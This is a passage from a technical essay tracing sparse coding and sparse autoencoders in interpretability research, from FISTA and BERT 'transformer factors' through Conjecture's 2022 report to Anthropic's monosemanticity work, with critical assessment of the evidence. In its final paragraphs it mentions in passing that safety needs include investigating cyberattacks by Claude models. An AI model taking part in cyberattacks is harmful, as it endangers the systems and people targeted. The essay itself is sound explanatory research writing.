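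Subtracting this constant makes the nonzero coefficients too small. For a single direction of length 1, minimizing ½(s − a)² + λa gives a = s − λ, so a feature with a true strength s of 1 gets a coefficient a of 0.73 when λ is 0.27. Choi and colleagues correct this by using the penalty only to choose the active directions, then refitting their strengths without it.

In dictionary learning, the directions are also unknown, and sparsity has to help find them. Suppose every data point is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). A dictionary with those two directions reconstructs each point with an L1 penalty of 1. If we rotate the dictionary by 45°, it still reconstructs every point perfectly, but the coefficients become 0.71 and ±0.71, and the penalty rises to 1.41. A squared penalty would be 1 for both dictionaries, so minimizing it wouldn't favor the correct directions. The L1 penalty is lower for the correct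 directions because each point contains only one feature.

Most classical algorithms alternate between updating the codes and updating the directions, as Olshausen and Field did. Choi and colleagues cite a proof by Agarwal and colleagues (2016) that such a method can recover an overcomplete dictionary if, among other assumptions, there is enough data and the starting point is close to the true dictionary. A close starting point is hard to guarantee for a language model because nobody knows the true dictionary.

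Experiments on artificial data are more encouraging. Choi and colleagues generated vectors with 768 entries from between 3,072 and 12,288 random directions, with about 60 active at a time. They inferred each code with FISTA, refitted it, and added a penalty when very similar directions were active together. They recovered the directions and coefficients almost perfectly in all 16 settings, even when some features were far more common than others. These refinements may be important, since Pacela and colleagues (2026) also inferred each code separately but reported worse recovery for larger dictionaries. But the artificial features occurred independently, so the experiment is only a limited test of the problem with "the" in physics, where the concern is features that tend to occur together.

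### From word senses to word vectors in context

Before transformers existed, researchers applied these methods to word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever its context. The vector for a word with several meanings, such as "apple", has to combine them. Manaal Faruqui and colleagues (2015) turned word embeddings into sparse, overcomplete codes, and Sanjeev Arora and colleagues (2018) used sparse coding to separate the senses of ambiguous words.

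In 2019 Juexiao Zhang, Yubei Chen, Brian Cheung and Olshausen used dictionary learning to visualize word embeddings. An example from this line of work splits the vector for "apple" into five weighted parts: mobile phones and IT (0.22), fruit (0.16), organism (0.11), dessert (0.09) and "other" (0.42). This separates the fruit from the technology company, but the largest part is "other", which leaves much of the vector without a clear description.

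Anant Subramanian and colleagues had by then used a sparse autoencoder to find similar factors in word embeddings. Researchers had therefore already applied the tool in "Towards Monosemanticity" to representations of language, though not to the inner layers of a transformer.

*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to transformers. Chen and Olshausen also co-authored this paper, so people as well as mathematics connect it to the 1996 work. Yun and colleagues studied BERT base, a 12-layer language model from Google. A transformer's vector for a word changes with the context, and they proposed that each such vector is a sparse sum of "transformer factors", just as the vector for "apple" is a sum of meanings.

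BERT represents each token with 768 numbers at every layer. The team expected information from early layers to persist in the residual stream, so they trained a single dictionary on the vectors from all layers. They noted that the 768 individual coordinates had no clear meaning, as one would expect without a privileged basis.

For each batch of 200 vectors, the team ran 1,000 steps of FISTA to find non-negative coefficients. They tried values of λ from 0.03 to 3 and chose 0.27. They then took one step to improve the dictionary, keeping every direction's length at 1 or less, and gave frequent words a lower weight so that "the" and "a" would not dominate. Training on 200,000 batches, or 40 million vectors, took about two days on one consumer graphics card. Anthropic used 8 billion vectors two years later.

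### What the transformer factors responded to

One factor responds to the word "left". At the input, its strongest activations include uses of "left" as a direction, as something remaining and as the past tense of "leave". By layer 4, its strongest activations are all on uses that mean leaving. The researchers could watch BERT resolve the ambiguity from one layer to the next, which would have been hard with a separate dictionary for each layer.

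They tested this factor on the Brown corpus, a collection of texts in which people have labeled every word's part of speech. They used only the factor's activation at layer 4 to decide whether "left" was a verb. The results below include F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted verbs that are correct) and recall (the share of true verbs found).

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
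| One factor with logistic regression | 97.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 |
| Fine-tuned BERT base | 97.5 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| Averaged perceptron tagger | 92.7 | 95.5 | 94.1 |

Matching a BERT model trained to label parts of speech is impressive for a single number found without labels. But the 0.2-point lead is too small to mean much, and the comparison covers only one word, which suits the factor. The logistic regression also needed labels to set its threshold. The result shows that the direction encodes the word's part of speech, but not that dictionary learning produces better classifiers.

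Other factors respond to longer patterns. One fires on measurements with a conversion in parentheses, such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". None of its 200 strongest activations fit that description at layers 4 or 6, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. Another fires on repeated phrases, whatever their content. The algorithm found both patterns without anyone specifying them in advance. This is its main advantage over probes, which can only find properties that a researcher has thought to test.

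The team also tested a factor for strings of adjectives by changing the adjectives in a sentence from a music review. The original sentence gave an activation of 9.5. Replacing its adjectives with other positive ones gave 9.2, negative ones 8.2, and neutral ones such as "electronic" 6.2, while an unrelated sentence gave zero. The factor seems to respond partly to expressions of opinion, because if it responded only to grammar, the neutral adjectives should have produced activations about as high as the others. The label "consecutive adjectives" is therefore good but incomplete.

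Most of the evidence comes from each factor's strongest activations, and Bricken and colleagues later warned that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when researchers examine only those. The factors could have the same problem. Yun and colleagues also changed BERT's input text but not the factors inside the model, so they didn't show that BERT uses these factors to produce its output.

It is also unclear whether the dictionary was overcomplete. Bricken and colleagues describe it as undercomplete, with fewer directions than the 768 dimensions, and "Scaling Monosemanticity" calls it "non-overcomplete". Both descriptions come from Anthropic, so they are not independent. Yun and colleagues wrote that the number of factors is "typically" larger than the number of dimensions, but they give no figure for BERT in their account of the method. The highest-numbered factor they discuss in the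 main text is 322, so the dictionary could have had either fewer or more than 768 factors.

The dictionary's size limits what the experiment can show about superposition. If the directions are linearly independent, as they can be when there are no more of them than dimensions, each vector has at most one exact code. Sparsity then helps determine the directions, but it isn't needed to pick among several exact codes, as it was in the plane. A dictionary of that size could reveal interpretable directions in BERT, but it could not separate more features than BERT has dimensions. So if Anthropic's description is right, Yun and colleagues brought dictionary learning to transformers but did not test it on the problem that superposition poses.

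## Sparse autoencoders, from the December 2022 report to October 2023

Yun and colleagues needed 1,000 steps of FISTA to find the codes for each batch of vectors. A sparse autoencoder replaces this search with a single calculation. It is a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce its own input while keeping most of its hidden units at zero. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an activation vector x goes through two steps:

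f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first line is the encoder, which produces the code f, with one number per feature. The second is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum of the columns of W_d. Those columns are the dictionary. The offset b_d removes a typical activation vector at the start and restores it at the end, and b_e sets a threshold for each feature. Training adjusts all the weights to minimize

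‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i,

averaged over the data. The second term is the L1 penalty, since ReLU keeps every f_i at zero or above. Each column of W_d has length 1, so the network can't avoid the penalty by rescaling.

This is nearly the loss that Olshausen and Field minimized in 1996. The sparse autoencoder adds an encoder, which learns to estimate the code for any input in one pass. The encoder is fast, but it computes each unit's activation from a single weighted sum of the input, without accounting for the other units' activations.

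The previous section's example in the plane, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, shows what this costs. For a point (x_1, x_2) with positive coordinates, the non-negative code with the lowest L1 norm is

(ReLU(x_1 − x_2), ReLU(x_2 − x_1), √2 min(x_1, x_2)).

One encoder unit can compute the first coefficient exactly, with weights (1, −1). The decoder direction for the same feature is (1, 0), so the encoder weights are tilted away from it, just far enough that the third feature has no effect on the unit's output. No single unit can compute the third coefficient, because it is the minimum of two numbers, which is a concave function, and the ReLU of a weighted sum is always convex. The autoencoder has to approximate that coefficient or learn different directions.

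In trained autoencoders, a feature's encoder and decoder weights also point in different directions. Bricken and colleagues found three base64 features with similar decoder directions but encoder weights that pointed further apart. Nanda, who replicated the work on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder weights.

### What the L1 penalty does to strengths

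The L1 penalty makes a sparse autoencoder's coefficients too small, as it does in FISTA. Lee Sharkey pointed this out, and a reader who had thought the penalty was exactly right for sparse reconstruction replied with an example. Suppose a feature's true strength is 2 and the autoencoder reconstructs it as *a*, with loss (2 − *a*)² + *a*. The derivative is 2*a* − 3, so the loss is lowest at *a* = 1.5, where it is 1.75. At the correct value, 2, the loss is 2.

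Weak features lose the largest share of their value. With the same penalty, a feature of strength 2 loses a quarter of its value, one of strength 1 loses half, and one of strength 0.5 disappears. The measured strengths can therefore be too low even when the dictionary contains the right directions.

### The December 2022 report

Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, tested whether an autoencoder finds the right directions. Their report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), used artificial data so that the right directions were known. They chose 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, which gave them twice as many features as dimensions, and made each data point a sum of about five features. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

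They scored the result by mean max cosine similarity, which is the cosine similarity between each true feature and the learned direction closest to it, averaged over all the true features. Perfect recovery scores 1, while 512 random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.2. Learned directions that match no true feature don't lower the score, so a dictionary can score well and still contain many spurious features.

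The autoencoder recovered the features almost completely when the L1 coefficient was between roughly 0.03 and 0.3. It also worked with a dictionary up to eight times larger than the true one. This surprised the team, who had thought an autoencoder might rebuild the data well using the wrong directions. That did happen when the L1 penalty was too weak, so a low reconstruction error alone doesn't show that a dictionary is correct.

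Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the team looked for indirect signs that a dictionary had found them. In the artificial data, some hidden units "died", meaning they permanently stopped activating, once the dictionary was too large. The losses stayed flat over the range of good penalties, and dictionaries of different sizes agreed best when the smaller one was the right size. The team then trained autoencoders on MLP activations from a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters, where the signs were unclear. No units died even in the largest dictionaries, the losses had no obvious peak to indicate the right size, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned different features.

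The lack of dead units, taken literally, implied over 100,000 features in 256 dimensions. Conjecture called this very weak evidence, but Sharkey later regretted giving a number at all because many people read too much into it. He strongly suspected that the team had undertrained the language-model autoencoders. If so, the estimate has little value, because training may have ended before surplus units went dead.

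Sharkey also regretted dividing the L1 penalty by the size of the dictionary, an error he thinks Logan Smith caught while working on a later paper. The division weakened the penalty as dictionaries grew, which probably helps explain why larger dictionaries needed larger coefficients in the report. It also means the range of 0.03 to 0.3 doesn't carry over to papers that define the penalty differently.

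In *Minor sparse coding update*, from early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge raised the number of features per dimension in the artificial data to eight and shrank the language model's residual stream from 256 dimensions to 16. They also described a random sample of 31 features from the language model. Some were clear, such as one for the 9 in dates like 19xx and another for the period after "Mr" and "Dr". They marked six as polysemantic or possibly so, and others look doubtful too, such as one for both "rational" and "terrorist". They had not yet compared the features with neurons or random directions, so the sample couldn't show that the autoencoder had improved on either.

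Hoagy Cunningham and Smith partially replicated the work, as did Robert Huben. Trenton Bricken replicated the artificial-data result at Anthropic.

### The first comparison with other methods

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) made the missing comparison in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a project Sharkey supervised. They mainly studied the residual streams of two open language models, Pythia-70M (512 dimensions) and Pythia-410M (1,024 dimensions). They used the same weights for the encoder and decoder, which halves the memory needed but rules out the tilt described above.

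GPT-4 wrote a description of each feature from five passages where the feature fired strongly. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activations on ten other passages, half of them chosen at random. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The team scored 150 features per method at each layer of Pythia-70M. They compared the autoencoder with the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, principal component analysis and independent component analysis (which looks for directions that are as statistically independent as possible).

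In the early layers, the autoencoder's features scored far higher than those from the alternative methods. By layer 4 they scored about the same as those from independent component analysis, and in layer 5, the last layer, they were barely better than the alternatives. The scores were also modest in absolute terms. The first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

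Dictionaries with fewer features than the residual stream has dimensions were about as interpretable as overcomplete ones. This weakens the link between interpretability and superposition. A high interpretability score shows that a method finds better directions than the alternatives, but the method may not have separated more features than there are dimensions.

The team's second experiment tested whether the features matter to the model. A model completing "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" should answer "Bob". The researchers ran Pythia-410M on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and saved the feature coefficients at layer 11. They then ran the original sentence and changed some of its coefficients to the saved values:

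x' = x + Σ_{j∈F} (c̄_j − c_j) f_j

Here f_j is the direction of feature j, c_j and c̄_j are its original and saved coefficients, and F is the set of features to change. An automatic search ranked the features by how much they helped. Moving the model's predictions a given distance toward those for the "Vanessa" sentence took fewer changes with sparse features than with principal components. An autoencoder trained without the L1 penalty didn't have this advantage, so sparsity was responsible.

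This is better evidence than the descriptions, because the autoencoder's training did not reward it for affecting the language model's output. But it covers only one simple task, and the sparser dictionaries could not bring the predictions as close to the target because they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Replacing the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with reconstructions raised perplexity from 25 to 40, which is an increase in loss of ln(40/25), or 0.47.

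The method had mixed success on MLP layers. Many features died. In some dictionaries with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half the features were active enough to score, so the surviving features no longer formed an overcomplete dictionary.

### What Anthropic took and added

Anthropic turned to sparse autoencoders after trying to train models without superposition and testing several classical dictionary learning methods. Bricken and colleagues give two reasons for choosing the autoencoder. The first is that it can process billions of vectors, and finding a feature that appears once in a million tokens takes a great deal of data.

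| | December 2022 | September 2023 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Six layers, 31 million parameters | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | One layer, 512 neurons |
| Activations | MLP | Mainly residual stream | MLP |
| Training vectors | About 15 million | 5–50 million | 8 billion |
| Encoder and decoder weights | Separate | Shared | Separate |

The second reason is that classical methods may be too strong. A long search might recover features that are present in the activations but that the model cannot read. An encoder unit applies a ReLU to a weighted sum, as a neuron does, so it should find only features that a layer of the model could find.

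That argument makes sense for a deep model, where a later MLP layer could do the same calculation. It is weaker for the one-layer transformer Anthropic studied, where no ReLU comes after the MLP activations and their effect on the output scores is almost linear. Even a sparse autoencoder is therefore more powerful than the part of the model that uses those activations.

Anthropic trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and studied one with 4,096 most closely. To reduce the number of dead units, the team introduced "resampling". At four points during training, they found the units that had not fired in the last 12,500 steps and pointed each one at an input that the autoencoder reconstructed badly, chosen with probability proportional to the square of its loss. They also gave each unit small encoder weights so that it fired only weakly at first. In the 4,096-feature dictionary, 168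 features still never fired on 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. The remaining 3,636 were about seven times the number of neurons, so Anthropic did get an overcomplete dictionary from an MLP layer.

Nanda's replication had no dead features, but more than half of its features fired very rarely, and almost all of those had nearly the same encoder weights. He could not work out what they responded to. A dictionary can thus have far fewer useful features than units.

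Anthropic also trained a second language model that differed only in its random starting weights, and trained a separate dictionary for it. For each feature in the first model, the team found the feature in the second whose activations correlated best with it over about 41 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons.

This recurrence suggests that the features aren't accidents of one training run. But the comparison somewhat favors features, because each feature had 4,096 possible matches and each neuron had only 512. Both models were also trained on the same text, so part of the agreement could come from the text rather than from what the models learned to do with it.

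### Who deserves credit

Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey and colleagues for focusing on dictionary learning, especially the sparse autoencoder, while Anthropic was exploring it as one of several parallel approaches. They mistakenly describe the earlier work as a study of a one-layer transformer, but the 2022 report and the 2023 update both used six-layer models.

According to the contributions statement, Bricken first implemented sparse autoencoders at Anthropic and argued for them. He and Adly Templeton then developed resampling and showed how much the amount of data matters. Bricken also had a small part in the Conjecture work. He commented on the 2022 report, and its appendix follows up a 2022 paper of his that indicated that autoencoders trained to remove noise learn sparse features. The Conjecture team confirmed that such autoencoders can also recover the true features.

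The two groups therefore influenced each other. The contributions statement gives no date for Bricken's first implementation, so it doesn't settle who started earlier. Subramanian and colleagues had already used sparse autoencoders on word embeddings, so neither group invented them. Sharkey's team published them as a remedy for superposition ten months before Anthropic did, and Cunningham's team published the first paper showing that they beat other methods on language models. Anthropic mainly added scale, resampling and a much closer study of individual features.

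Sharkey estimates that the 2022 report sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months. The low figure is plausible because Anthropic was already working on the idea.

### Do the features belong to the model?

Interpretable features might reflect the text rather than the model. Any given word is absent from most positions in a text, so words are already sparse, and a network may pass that structure along without having learned anything. Anthropic checked this in 2023 by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in its model and training a dictionary on the shuffled model. Many of the new features fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". The team couldn't make much sense of the rest, and concluded that training had given the original model a richer structure.

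In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran a larger version of the test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the trained models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature, then tried to pick out the passages in which the feature's active tokens were marked correctly. In the largest model, features from the trained and random versions scored about the same. A control in which each token received a new random vector at each appearance scored close to chance, so the test could detect a complete lack of structure.

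This is stronger evidence against the automated scores than against the autoencoders. For the smallest models, features from the random versions scored lower than those from the trained versions, in line with Anthropic's result. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues first titled the paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then changed the title to attribute the problem to the metrics.

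Earlier evidence from chess suggests the opposite. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess is a poor guide to language because a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. This explanation is reasonable, but it also suggests that random networks look interpretable mainly when their input is made of interpretable pieces.

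The better evidence for Anthropic's features is their effect on the output. When the team removed a feature for Arabic script, the model got worse at predicting Arabic script. Removing a feature that only reflected the text wouldn't be expected to do this. Still, changing a direction can have a sensible effect even if the model's real unit is a broader feature, or a group of features, that overlaps with it. In his comments on the 2022 report, Sharkey similarly thinks autoencoders find directions that are easy to separate in the activations, which may not be the ones most relevant to the network's function. He also thinks their features are probably too fine-grained.

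The features also leave out part of what the model does. Anthropic reports that its 4,096-feature dictionary recovers 79% of the loss reduction that the MLP layer provides, and that its largest dictionary recovers 94.5%. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argues that a model can lose much of its ability even when percentages like these are high. He estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model's residual stream usually made the model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Nanda replied that such estimates are hard to make accurately. Bushnaq's basic objection is still sound, because the percentages are measured against deleting the whole layer, which is a very low bar, and the last few percent may contain most of the rare features.

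Anthropic's change of direction in December 2026 adds little to this evidence, because Lindsey justifies it mainly by urgent safety needs, which now include investigating cyberattacks by Claude models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a year earlier.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) describes one of Anthropic's newer tools, an autoencoder that uses text in place of a dictionary and sparse code. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. As with sparse autoencoders, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, so the team checked its findings about Claude Opus 4.6 with other methods.
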